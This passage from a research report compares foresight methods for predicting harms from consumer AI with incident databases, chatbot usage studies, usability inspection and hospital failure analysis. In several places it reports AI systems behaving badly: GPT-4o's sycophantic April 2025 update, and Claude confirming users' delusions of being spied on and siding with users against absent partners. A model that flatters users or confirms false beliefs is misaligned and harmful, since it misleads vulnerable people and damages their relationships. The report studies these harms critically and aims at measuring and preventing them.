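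The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms, so a scorer who uses it can already count the 2024 warning as a match on the type of harm, but one who requires a court finding cannot yet do so.

### Failures of imagination, estimation and action

A company can fail to prevent a harm because nobody thought of it, because people thought of it but expected it to be rare or mild, or because they took it seriously and still didn't act. OpenAI's accounts contain some of each:

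| Failure | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination | Kinds of GPT-3 misuse that staff hadn't anticipated | Asking more people, with different backgrounds, to imagine uses |
| Estimation | GPT-3 misuse that was more common than expected; the growth of personal advice in ChatGPT | Counting what people do in trials and after release |
| Action | Sycophancy, which staff had discussed but didn't test for before the April update | A sycophancy test, and someone with the authority to delay a release |

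Design fiction is most useful when people have failed to imagine a risk. It might have helped a little with the April update even though people already knew about the risk, because a story about a man whose chatbot praises his plan to stop taking his medication could have persuaded managers to take the testers' unease more seriously.

It can be difficult to tell afterwards whether a developer underestimated a harm or failed to act on it. Suppose a test for emotional reliance is worth running if the chance of the harm is above 0.4%. Skipping the test is reasonable for a team that puts the chance at 0.1%, though that estimate may be bad, but a team that puts it at 5% and skips the test has failed to act. The system card gives no probability for emotional reliance, so outsiders can't tell which happened. Its remark that the early cases "appear benign" suggests an underestimate, while the state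 attorneys general allege that OpenAI ignored dangers it should have known about. Internal documents that come out in the lawsuits may help to settle this.

The states claim that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. OpenAI's own account of the April update shows that managers trusted users' approval over their testers' unease, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted users to become dependent. However, OpenAI chose what to include in that account.

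Both cases suggest that experts can often name the kind of harm in advance, even when they misjudge how it will happen or how common it will be. But published cases probably make experts look more imaginative than they are, because researchers can find records of harms that someone foresaw but have no forecast to check for harms that nobody imagined. Both cases also come from one company that chose to discuss its mistakes, and other developers may have done better or worse.

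A harm register could make the three failures easier to tell apart if each entry had a date, an estimated probability, the name of the person responsible and a test result that would delay the release. For Bramble, the organisers might write that false reassurance after a fall has a 5% chance of causing a serious injury in the first year, and that a failure rate above 1% in testing would delay the launch. If managers then released Bramble with the 31% failure rate from the first test, a later investigator would know that they had imagined the harm, estimated its probability and released the product anyway.

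## What records of use and incidents show that scenarios leave out

A scorer who starts from a forecast, such as OpenAI's warning about emotional reliance, can only check harms that somebody imagined. To find harms that nobody imagined, the scorer has to start from what happened and check whether any scenario included it. The two large records of what happened with consumer AI are incident databases, which collect harms mostly from press reports, and usage studies, which sort large samples of real conversations, usually without anyone reading them.

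### Incidents from the press

The AI Incident Database took its idea from aviation, where investigators examine accidents in detail and publish their findings, but it has no such investigators. Anyone can submit a news report through a web form, and editors decide whether to add it. For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded the database in March 2025 and found 962 incidents with 4,743 reports. Most contributors had submitted one report, but a handful had submitted hundreds, and the busiest of these were current or former editors. The collection therefore depends partly on what a few people happened to read.

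Since 2023 the editors have also tagged public responses to incidents, hoping that developers would explain what had gone wrong. Richards and colleagues found responses to only 48 incidents. Journalists can often establish that a chatbot gave a harmful answer but rarely why, so the database is better for checking predictions about kinds of harm than about their causes.

For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) took the 499 generative AI cases from this database and the AIAAIC Repository. For each case, two researchers coded who was hurt, up to two harms, and every failure mode that contributed. They identified 14 failure modes, which Li and colleagues later reused in their survey about the fictional chatbot Waso.

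| Stage | Failure modes (number of incidents) |
|---|---|
| Design | Problematic data collection and use (86); poor training data (25); resource demands (3) |
| Development and testing | Hallucination (56); output that ignores the context, such as gibberish (36); misbehaviour when someone tries to trick the system (19); failed safeguards (13); poor commonsense reasoning (2) |
| Release | Use the developer hadn't anticipated (6); unclear information about what the system can do (3) |
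| Use | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); unchecked use for professional work (23); disputes over whether someone used AI (7) |

Malicious use contributed to 40% of the incidents and hallucination to 11%, but the survey participants often named hallucination and rarely named malicious use. The nut-free recipe in the survey is an example of the rarest failure mode, which occurred in two of the 499 incidents.

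Some of these recorded harms are partly conjecture, because the two researchers assumed the worst when reports didn't establish whether anyone had been hurt. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded the decision as wrong. A scorer who matches a scenario with such an entry is checking it against a guess rather than an established harm.

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, looked only at deliberate misuse and left out accidents such as hallucinations. They collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using a program that monitors news and social media as well as a manual search. The most frequent tactic was impersonating a real person, usually in audio or video. These are the five tactics they counted most often:

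| Tactic | Count |
|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 56 |
| Creating fake online personas | 48 |
| Producing or spreading material in bulk | 44 |
| Faking evidence, such as pictures of events | 34 |
| Making sexual images of adults without consent | 24 |

The most common goals were influencing public opinion (27%), making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%). Marchal and colleagues describe these as shares of cases, but their table gives counts of tactics, so a political campaign that used three tactics adds three to the total. A tactic could also count more than once if it used several media.

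Most of this misuse needed little skill. Nearly all the attacks on AI systems themselves were demonstrations by researchers. The only two real cases involved a tool that artists use to spoil their pictures for AI training and a chatbot without the usual content filters. Earlier foresight studies had explored how people might exploit advanced AI, and public discussion had concentrated on sophisticated attacks. A workshop that focused on highly skilled hackers would have missed most of what reached the news, including people using AI to produce bad travel guides to sell on Amazon.

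### Counting what people type

In a usage study, a language model labels each conversation or message in a large sample. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) includes the instructions for one such label. The model reads a user's latest message, with the earlier messages as context, and answers 1 if it seems related to work and 0 if not. The example of work is "rewrite this HR complaint" and the example of non-work is "does ice reduce pimples?" Most messages are probably this easy to sort, but a beautician could ask the second question at work.

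Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, applied this method to a representative sample of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Together, practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the sample contained 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans, and that the researchers didn't read any messages. Users asked for information or advice in about 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to do something in 40%, and did neither in 11%, for example because they were reflecting or playing.

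Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in the ChatGPT sample, although an article in Harvard Business Review, using evidence from online forums, had called therapy and companionship the top use of generative AI. Global averages can also hide differences between countries. A later study with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), separated coursework from personal use and found that personal use made up 55.0% of conversations in Nigeria and 63.7% in Brazil. Work made up only 18.5% in India, where the sample was young and included many students.

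Some studies look more closely at personal conversations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and MIT searched for signs of loneliness, affection and dependence, and also ran a four-week trial. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counts conversations in which people turned to its chatbot Claude for emotional or psychological reasons. The company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers people who asked what they should do in their own lives, and measures how often Claude was sycophantic.

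The fourth study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is about disempowerment. It looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs, or lead them to judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation in which Claude confirmed a delusion would be graded as a severe risk to the person's view of reality. The grades mostly measure the potential for harm, not whether anyone was harmed.

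| Study | Sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | Over 3 million ChatGPT conversations; 4,076 survey replies; 981 people in the trial | A small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional signs; very heavy use went with signs of dependence |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 4.5 million Claude conversations | 2.9% emotional; under 0.5% companionship or roleplay |
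| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 | Severe potential to distort reality in 0.076%; severe user vulnerability in about 1 in 300 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, cut to 639,000 with one per user | About 6% sought personal guidance; 9% of those contained sycophancy |

The earlier study counted emotional exchanges and found a rate of 2.9%, while the later one counted requests for guidance, including questions about debt and careers, and found 6%. The later study also kept only one conversation per user, which reduces the influence of heavy users. The two rates therefore don't show that personal use of Claude doubled in a year.

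### Six things one episode tends to omit

A typical scenario follows one person using a product for its advertised purpose on one day. Some of the behaviour in these records doesn't fit such a story.

People use products for purposes their makers didn't intend. Anthropic did not design Claude for emotional support, but found 131,484 emotional conversations in its 2025 sample. Storytellers did anticipate this. Anthropic mentions the films *Blade Runner* and *Her*, and several people in the survey by Kieslich and colleagues wrote about chatbots as companions or therapists. Those writers could choose what their characters did with the chatbot, whereas the researchers in the Waso survey had already decided that the user wanted a recipe or a weekend plan. In the Bramble workshop, the organisers could leave the product page as it is and ask participants what else Irena might use the speaker for,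 and someone would probably suggest asking it whether she can take another painkiller.

A single episode also can't show change over many conversations. In the four-week trial by Phang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to have worse emotional well-being. The researchers assigned different versions of the chatbot and different instructions, but they didn't assign how much people used it, so heavy use may have made people feel worse, or people who felt worse may have used it more. The effect of voice was also less simple than OpenAI's staff had feared when they wrote about GPT-4o. In an earlier sample, most emotional signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones, but in the trial, voice was associated with better well-being after the researchers accounted for time spent.

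Scenarios have anticipated slow change when the task covered a long enough period. Stories set five years ahead included dependence on chatbots, and the organisers wrote Marek's gradual loss of interest in phoning his mother into the Bramble story. Change can also happen within one long conversation, which is easier to test. Anthropic noticed that coaching or counselling sometimes turned into companionship in longer conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort reality, the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

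AI products often harm people who never used them, as in most of the incidents that Li and colleagues coded. In one case described by Marchal and colleagues, scammers tricked a finance worker into transferring $25 million by impersonating several of the worker's colleagues on a video call. Scenario writers have been good at foreseeing this kind of harm when they had a villain in mind. The victims in the 2019 election stories were voters and candidates, and in the SWAMI story the burglars robbed a friend of the woman whose clothing tag they had read.

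Participants seem to have given less thought to harm that nobody intends. Claude sometimes agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, and Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships. The partner may never know about the conversation. To notice the problem, participants would need a scenario that follows the partner or at least gives the partner a few lines.

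Mundane errors are common, but few people would write a story about one. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) analyses 150 failures in systems that combine several AI components, using engineers' reports from open-source projects and companies. Each failure had a documented cause and either visibly affected users or alerted the engineer on duty. The most common types included hallucination when the system had retrieved irrelevant material (12 incidents), a mismatch between users' questions and the stored documents (11), and one slow service causing others to time out (10). The collection documents failures that seldom reach the news, but it can't show that timeouts are more common than scams, because it covers only technical faults and many of the systems aren't consumer products.

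Ordinary people's scenarios did fairly well at foreseeing poor output. Basoah's workshops produced a story about an assistant that muddled meetings and messages, and poor output was one of the failures that people in the Waso survey named most often. A short survey question may work better than a story here, because nobody has to make a wrong answer interesting. The mechanism would still be hard to guess, since few people outside engineering would think of a timeout.

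Rare events add up when many people use a product. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. Sharma and colleagues chose 100 million as an illustration, and other chatbots may have different rates. According to the news site The Decoder, milder forms occurred in about one in every 50 to 70 conversations. In the severe cases, Claude told some users that coincidences and technical glitches proved people were spying on them, with words such as "CONFIRMED". A tester who read 1,000 random conversations would have only about a 53% chance of finding at least one severe case (1 − 0.99924¹⁰⁰⁰).

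People can imagine rare and terrible outcomes, such as the suicides in some of the stories about AI and the news, but imagining them doesn't show how often they will happen. The most common uses are also not always the riskiest. Software development makes up about 40% of Claude conversations, but its rate of potential disempowerment is under 1%, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. A team that chooses a realistic story about the most typical user could therefore focus on a use where this particular risk is lowest.

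Updates can change a product after its release, which can make a correct prediction less relevant. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT users in April 2025 and was gone within days. In Anthropic's tests on difficult past conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic had added training examples aimed at this problem, but it had changed other things too, so it couldn't say how much the examples had helped.

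A change that follows an update may have other causes. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took several months, and a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started rating conversations.

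Lee and colleagues came closest to anticipating updates when they showed teenagers a current and a future version of each health product. Their future versions added features, such as diagnosing mental illness, whereas the GPT-4o update changed how an existing product talked to people. Such a change can upset users. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, both heavy users and others were sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and the heavy users reported slightly more distress. Bramble's organisers could add one more artefact, a release note that reads, "Bramble is now even more cheerful!", and ask participants to write Irena's next conversation.

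### Harms that reach neither record

Incident databases favour events that happen at a particular moment. Li and colleagues point out that nobody can date the loss of a skill or the growth of an addiction, so these harms are unlikely to be recorded as incidents. People also hide some uses of AI, such as cheating on coursework. Both gaps make scenarios look less accurate than they are, because the databases contain few cases that could match stories about lost skills and dependence.

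The choice of database can also affect who appears to be harmed. Li's team found that most generative AI incidents harmed people who weren't using the system. They contrast this with Velázquez and colleagues' analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found that most harmed the user. Li's team thinks generative AI causes different kinds of harm, which is plausible given how many of its incidents involve deepfakes. But some of the difference may come from the method, because Li's team classified incidents by hand and the earlier study used language models.

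Conversation logs have nearly the opposite bias. Sharma and colleagues first removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent, because they didn't think Claude should empower such people. This is reasonable in a study of disempowerment, but it excludes the largest category in the incident data. Suppose a register predicts that scammers will use a chatbot to write phishing emails and that the chatbot will confirm a frightened user's belief that neighbours are following her. A scorer who used only the incident data would find plenty of matches for the phishing prediction and few for the one about the frightened user, while a scorer who used only the disempowerment study would miss the phishing entirely.

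Logs also don't show what happens after the user stops typing. In the guidance study, Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone had followed Claude's advice, or whom they would have asked instead. Sharma's team found some consequences because people came back and described them. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many quickly regretted it. One complained, "it wasn't me". This count leaves out anyone who never returned to the conversation.

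Some people harmed by a chatbot don't realise that anything has gone wrong. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had come to believe something false and, in some cases, had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users still held the belief, so they had no reason to complain to Anthropic or talk to a journalist about the chatbot. A serious harm could therefore easily be missing from every incident database.

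Users' satisfaction is poor evidence of safety, because someone whom a chatbot has convinced that he is a prophet may well feel good about it. In its 2025 study, Anthropic found that people's messages tended to become slightly more positive during emotional conversations and called the lack of clear negative spirals "reassuring", but the study did not examine delusions. Sharma's team later found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

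The labels contain errors. One category in the disempowerment study was for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also included conversations in which users made Claude call them "Master", which is the reverse. Sharma's team reports that the model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard because there are only four levels, and a program that graded everything "mild" would meet it in every case except the severe ones.

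Long conversations are especially easy to mislabel. In part of their work, Phang and colleagues flagged a conversation if a classifier detected a sign such as affectionate language in any of its messages. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 10% of conversations with 10 messages and 63% of those with 100, even if none contains affectionate language. These errors alone would make emotional use appear to rise with conversation length. The researchers ran a separate analysis to adjust for this bias.

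Grading errors distort estimates most when the event is rare. If the grader wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the reported 0.076%. The filter could also have removed real cases, since it lost slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Outsiders can't check the original conversations because they are private, but Sharma's team published its instructions so that other companies could repeat the study. Anthropic could settle much of the doubt by asking users for permission to have people read a few hundred conversations that the grader marked as severe, then publishing how many were correctly labelled.

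## How well experts and users predict problems in other fields

Few researchers have had both a list of foreseen AI harms and a good record of what went wrong later. Usability researchers have been able to compare predictions with outcomes since the early 1990s, because they can ask experts what will confuse people about software and then watch people use it. Hospital safety researchers and futurists have also checked some of their predictions. Most of these forecasters knew more about their subject than workshop participants can know about an unbuilt product, so their scores are a rough guide to how much to expect from design fiction.

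### Experts inspecting software

In heuristic evaluation, experts look through an interface and note where it breaks any of a list of general principles (heuristics). A well-known list by Rolf Molich and Jakob Nielsen includes speaking the user's language and providing feedback. An expert inspecting a hotel's booking system might predict that receptionists won't know whether they have finished checking in a guest, because nothing on the screen confirms it. Researchers can then ask receptionists to check in a guest while thinking aloud, and see whether they are unsure.

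*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) reports that in one of the original studies, a single evaluator found 20% to 50% of an interface's problems, and five evaluators together found 55% to 90%. These figures measure only the share of known problems that evaluators found and don't count false alarms.

Hvannberg, Law and Lárusdóttir (2007) counted both missed problems and false alarms in *Heuristic evaluation*. Twenty evaluators, nearly all of them final-year computing students, inspected EducaNext, a website where lecturers share teaching materials. They predicted 85 different problems. The researchers then designed eight tasks to take users to the parts of the site where the evaluators expected trouble, and watched ten university staff attempt them. The users ran into 58 problems, 32 of which the evaluators had predicted. That share may be higher than it would be for the whole site, because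 the tasks kept users away from parts where the evaluators expected no trouble.

In *A Comparison of User Testing and Heuristic Evaluation Methods*, Maguire and Isherwood (2019) asked 16 people with some knowledge of usability to inspect a shopping site and an airline booking site, and 16 people without that knowledge to try to complete tasks on the same sites. The inspectors listed 166 different problems and the users 36. Only about 17 problems, 9% of all the different problems found, were on both lists. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing* (Lauesen and Musgrove, 2005) gives a rule of thumb for inspections early in development, when only a mock-up exists.

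| | Coverage | Precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hvannberg and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Maguire and Isherwood | 0.47 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Lauesen and Musgrove, rule of thumb | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 50% |

Coverage is similar in all three rows, but precision varies widely. Precision is very low for the shopping and airline sites partly because of the study's design, which let the inspectors look anywhere while the users kept to a few tasks. Many of the inspectors' predictions may have been correct for pages that no user visited.

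Better tests don't eliminate the false alarms, though. Cockton and Woolrych (2001), in *Understanding inspection methods*, had 99 analysts inspect a drawing program in groups and designed the user tests to check every prediction thoroughly, yet 65% of the predictions were false. Woolrych, Cockton and Hindmarch, in *Falsification Testing for Usability Inspection Method Assessment*, reject the argument, sometimes made in defence of inspection, that a problem can be real even if no test has revealed it. Their case is good for faults that would trouble most people who came across them, but a small test can easily miss rarer ones. If a problem affects 5% of users, a test with ten users has a 60% chance of missing it (0.95¹⁰). In the EducaNext test, 24 of the 58 problems affected only one user each, so testing more users would probably have revealed more problems.

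Inspectors can find a real fault but misjudge its effect. In *Sale Must End*, Cockton and Woolrych (2002) give the example of a misleading message at the bottom of the screen, which does no harm if users never read it. Inspectors also miss problems that build up over several harmless-looking steps. Both errors seem likely with a chatbot, since a worrying sentence may not affect most readers and a long conversation can go wrong without any single bad reply.

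The lists of principles seem to have helped less than the evaluators' own knowledge. Cockton and Woolrych found that 69% of predictions cited a principle that didn't fit the problem, and suspected that analysts had often noticed a problem by common sense and then looked for a principle to justify it. Many of the EducaNext evaluators said they worked this way, and they did about equally well with either of two lists. A deck of cards naming types of AI harm could have the same weakness, and a company might gain more by inviting people who know the users, such as the nurse in the Bramble workshop.

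Experts are better at finding serious problems than the low precision suggests. *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) compared four methods on the same product before its release. Inspection by several specialists found the most serious problems with the least effort, along with many minor ones.

### Different experts, different problems

Two experts who inspect the same product often find very different problems. Usability researchers call this the evaluator effect, and they usually measure agreement by dividing the number of problems that both people found by the number that at least one of them found. If two people each list ten problems and four are the same, their agreement is 4/16, or 25%. With more than two people, researchers average this figure over every pair.

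Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies for *The evaluator effect* (2003) and found that average agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. Agreement among the EducaNext evaluators was lower still, at under 5%.

Some of this disagreement arises because evaluators look at different parts of a product, but they also disagree when they watch the same recordings of the same users. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators each analyse the same four recorded sessions. They found 93 problems in total, of which 20% were noticed by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro collected 33 results and found a median agreement of 27%, which rose to 59% in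 studies where evaluators had watched the same users. He also found that only one study had defined when two descriptions counted as the same problem, so some of the variation may come from how researchers matched the descriptions.

Experienced professionals also differ in which problems they find and how serious they consider them. For *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) asked 19 experienced usability specialists to analyse recordings of five users. Nine analysed moderated sessions and ten analysed unmoderated ones. On average, each specialist reported about a third of the problems found by their group as a whole. When several specialists in a group reported the same problem, at least one called it critical and another called it minor in 24% to 30% of cases. If a company asked only one of these specialists which problems to fix first, the answer would depend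 heavily on which specialist it asked.

This disagreement also casts doubt on user tests as a standard for judging predictions. Lauesen and Musgrove compared 17 professional teams that had evaluated a New York hotel's booking system, eight by inspection and nine by user testing. Performance varied widely between teams but did not differ significantly between the two methods. The inspectors may have been unusually good, or the user tests may have been too inconsistent to show an advantage. Either way, some of the false alarms in other studies would probably have counted as hits if someone else had run the user tests.

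*Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025) found that GPT-4o, now an old model, identified 21.2% of the problems that human experts had found in a web system, plus 27 that they hadn't. The overlap between two human experts is often no higher. Only tests with users could show how many of the 27 were real problems.

The usual remedy is to combine several people's lists. This raises coverage, because only one person has to notice a problem, but it tends to lower precision, because one person's mistake is enough to add a false alarm. In one of Cockton and Woolrych's studies, coverage multiplied by precision was highest with seven or eight analysts and then fell slightly. A team worried about serious harms should probably keep adding people after that point. Deleting every problem that only one analyst had reported wasn't a good way to improve precision, because it would have removed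 four real problems along with nine false alarms.

### Failure analysis in hospitals

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the established method most like writing a harm register. Aerospace and car companies used it before hospitals adopted it in the 1990s. A team of people with different jobs diagrams the steps of a process and lists how each step could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next. The team then scores the failures and decides which ones to prevent.

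*Health care failure mode and effect analysis* (Van Tilburg, Leistikow and colleagues, 2006) describes how a team analysed the use of vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, on a children's cancer ward in Utrecht. The team included doctors, nurses, pharmacy staff and a patient's parent. They divided the process into prescribing the drug, handling the order in the pharmacy and giving the drug to the child, and listed 61 possible failures. They classed 14 as high risk, decided that existing rules dealt well enough with ten of those, and made five recommendations about the other four. The work took seven meetings and 140 hours of staff time. Van Tilburg and colleagues concluded that the method was useful for detecting failures. However, a list of possible failures can't show how many of them happen.

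Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, made that comparison. In 2009, two teams from different hospitals in the same English health trust had separately analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams had the same instructions and the same subject, but Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, shows how little their results had in common:

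| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible failures | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total risk score | 1,165 | 4,518 | Not applicable |

The teams agreed on about 20% of failures (17 of 83) by the usability researchers' measure. They also disagreed about which five failures mattered most, so the two hospitals would have spent money on different precautions.

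Shebl and colleagues then searched the trust's database for incidents involving the two drugs between January 2006 and January 2009. They found 22 relevant incidents, and the teams' lists included 13 of them, a coverage of 0.59. Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses, where a patient didn't get the drug. Neither team had listed this problem, although it was the most common type of incident in the database. All these incidents had happened before the teams met, in the hospitals where their members worked.

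The teams may have focused on the wrong actions staff could take and overlooked the possibility that staff would do nothing. Participants in a workshop on an AI product could make the same mistake by discussing only what the product does. Organisers could ask at each step what would happen if the product did nothing.

Outside reviewers can also find gaps. Shebl and colleagues wrote to 56 other members of staff about the teams' work and received comments from only three, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

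The teams' precision is much harder to judge, because hospital staff report very few of their errors. One comparison cited by Shebl and colleagues found that reporting systems contained only about 6% of the harmful events that researchers could find in patients' records. The teams listed about 83 different failures, and the 13 incidents can match at most 13 of them, which gives a precision of no more than 0.16. But most of the unmatched failures may have happened without anyone reporting them.

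Under-reporting also makes the frequencies harder to compare. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Shebl and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two sets of estimates. They think the teams may have overestimated the risks by imagining the worst. But if staff report only 6% of events, a failure that happens every month will appear in the database about once every 17 months, so the teams' estimates may have been close.

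The scoring system is also flawed. In standard FMEA, teams rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. A fairly mild but common failure can score 3 × 8 × 8 = 192, the same as a severe but uncommon one rated 8 × 3 × 8. Adding one point of severity raises the mild failure's score to 256 but the severe one's only to 216. Multiplying the ratings makes little sense because they are rankings, and a severity of 8 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a severity of 4. Bramble's organisers would do better to estimate a probability and a cost in money, which they can multiply, or to discuss the entries without scoring them.

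### Forecasts in a futures journal

Usability and hospital researchers predict problems in systems that already exist. Futures researchers look years ahead, as design fiction usually does. Barbosa, Lyra and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight to foresight*, used software to search 203 articles published in the European Journal of Futures Research between 2013 and 2022 for statements about future events. They found 214 events, 52 of which should have happened by the end of 2023, and compared each of those with official statistics, academic papers or news reports. A few examples show the range of results:

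| Predicted for 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 90% of people have access to mobile broadband | 93% did |
| 70% of people own a smartphone | About 66% did |
| The EU and US together produce about 30% of the world's GDP | They produced about 43% |
| 25 billion, 50.1 billion or 75 billion connected devices (three predictions) | There were about 10 to 12 billion |
| Google's driverless car goes into mass production | It didn't |
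| 1.4 billion international tourist arrivals | About 407 million, because of the pandemic |

Barbosa and colleagues report that only a few events happened exactly as expected. Many others partly happened, many didn't happen at all, and a few went the opposite way. They deliberately didn't give a score because they think events in futures research often unfold slightly differently from the forecast. This is reasonable for smartphones, where 66% is close to 70%, but nobody can quote a success rate from the study without first deciding how close a forecast must be to count as correct.

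The study's fact-check also went wrong for four of the 52 events. These are minimum shares of biofuel that a law required for 2015 to 2018, rising from 8% to 15%. The figures match a Finnish law, but Barbosa and colleagues checked them against the *Annual Energy Outlook*, a US government report about American energy. Legal targets are also a poor test of foresight, because lawmakers are announcing what they want to happen.

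Barbosa and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses. People may have prevented some events by preparing for them, and the pandemic upset many forecasts for 2020 to 2022. Some events also came from alternative scenarios in the same article, which could not all come true however well the writers understood the subject.

This last problem affects design fiction less than it affects forecasts about whole countries. Events in Europe in 2020 could turn out only one way, but Bramble has 200,000 households, so all three endings from the workshop could come true in different homes.

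The journal's authors did not include a pandemic among their 52 dated events, yet the pandemic affected many of those events. Like any check that starts from forecasts, this one couldn't show what else the authors had missed.

### What people say they will do

Participants in scenarios often have to predict their own behaviour as well as a product's. A participant in the survey about the chatbot Waso said they wouldn't ask an AI for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy. In one ending of the Bramble story, Irena unplugs the speaker after it tells her son everything. How much harm a product does depends partly on whether people act this way, and psychologists have studied that question for decades.

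In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran published a meta-analysis of 47 experiments in which researchers changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

People's intentions predict what they won't do better than what they will do. Sheeran's 2002 review of studies of behaviour such as exercise and cancer screening found that typically only about half of the people who intended to do something did it, while fewer than 10% of those who didn't intend to do it did.

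Anyone compiling a register should therefore be cautious about safeguards that depend on effort. Parents may sincerely say they will read the transcripts of their child's conversations with a toy, and Marek may say he will still phone his mother twice a week. Treating these promises as facts will make the harms look smaller than they are. The exact percentages probably don't apply to AI, and the error may even reverse for things that are easy and pleasant, with people doing them more than they predict. Confiding in a chatbot late at night takes almost no effort, so people who say they would never do it may be less reliable than people who say they won't exercise.

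Economists have found a similar gap, called hypothetical bias, between what people say they would pay and what they pay when real money is at stake. A 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues covered 28 studies with 83 comparisons of hypothetical and actual payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 1.35. The average ratio was 2.6 because a few studies found very large differences.

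This finding matters when a company asks whether customers would pay for a safer product. If participants say they would pay an extra $5 a month for a version of Bramble that keeps no recordings, the company shouldn't assume that they will buy it, or that those who don't buy it are happy to have their conversations recorded. It is less useful for judging whether participants have named the right harms, because naming a harm, such as a fall in the bathroom, doesn't involve paying for anything.

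### Acting a situation out

People may predict their own behaviour better if they act it out first. In a user enactment, researchers build a simple set, such as a room in a home, ask people to play short scenes there with mock-ups of a future product, and then interview them. In 2012, William Odom and colleagues described five years of work with this method, which they developed for products so unfamiliar that people have no existing habits to describe.

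A speculative enactment also gives participants something real to gain or lose. Chris Elsden and colleagues, who proposed the term in 2017, had earlier held a speed-dating event where single people introduced themselves with profiles made from their personal data. The researchers had invented this form of dating, but the participants were meeting real strangers and had to decide what to reveal. Someone who only read a story about the event could claim to be completely open about their data without risking embarrassment.

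Neither group compared how people behaved in an enactment with how people later used a similar product, so their work doesn't show that enactments predict better than stories. The usability research offers some indirect support for enactments. Lauesen and Musgrove write that inspectors who carry out tasks themselves, instead of looking at one screen after another, may do almost as well as a user test. The research on payments also suggests that real consequences change people's answers. But observers of an enactment would probably disagree about what they saw, as did the evaluators who watched the same recordings.

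To test the method directly, Bramble's makers could give half of a group of older people the story about Irena and ask the other half to spend an afternoon with a mock-up, knowing that a son or daughter would receive a real note that evening. Everyone would then predict what they would tell Bramble and what they would want it to keep private. After the participants had used a working prototype for a month, the researchers could compare each person's predictions with what they had done. If the people who used the mock-up made fewer errors, the extra effort might be worthwhile.

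### Products without a fixed interface or task

The evaluator effect, in which usability experts find different problems on the same screens, very probably carries over to AI products, because people who imagine a chatbot have far more room to differ. A company should therefore ask several groups to list possible harms separately before they compare results.

The overlap between two groups also gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many animals live in an area:

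estimated total = (number found by group A × number found by group B) ÷ number found by both

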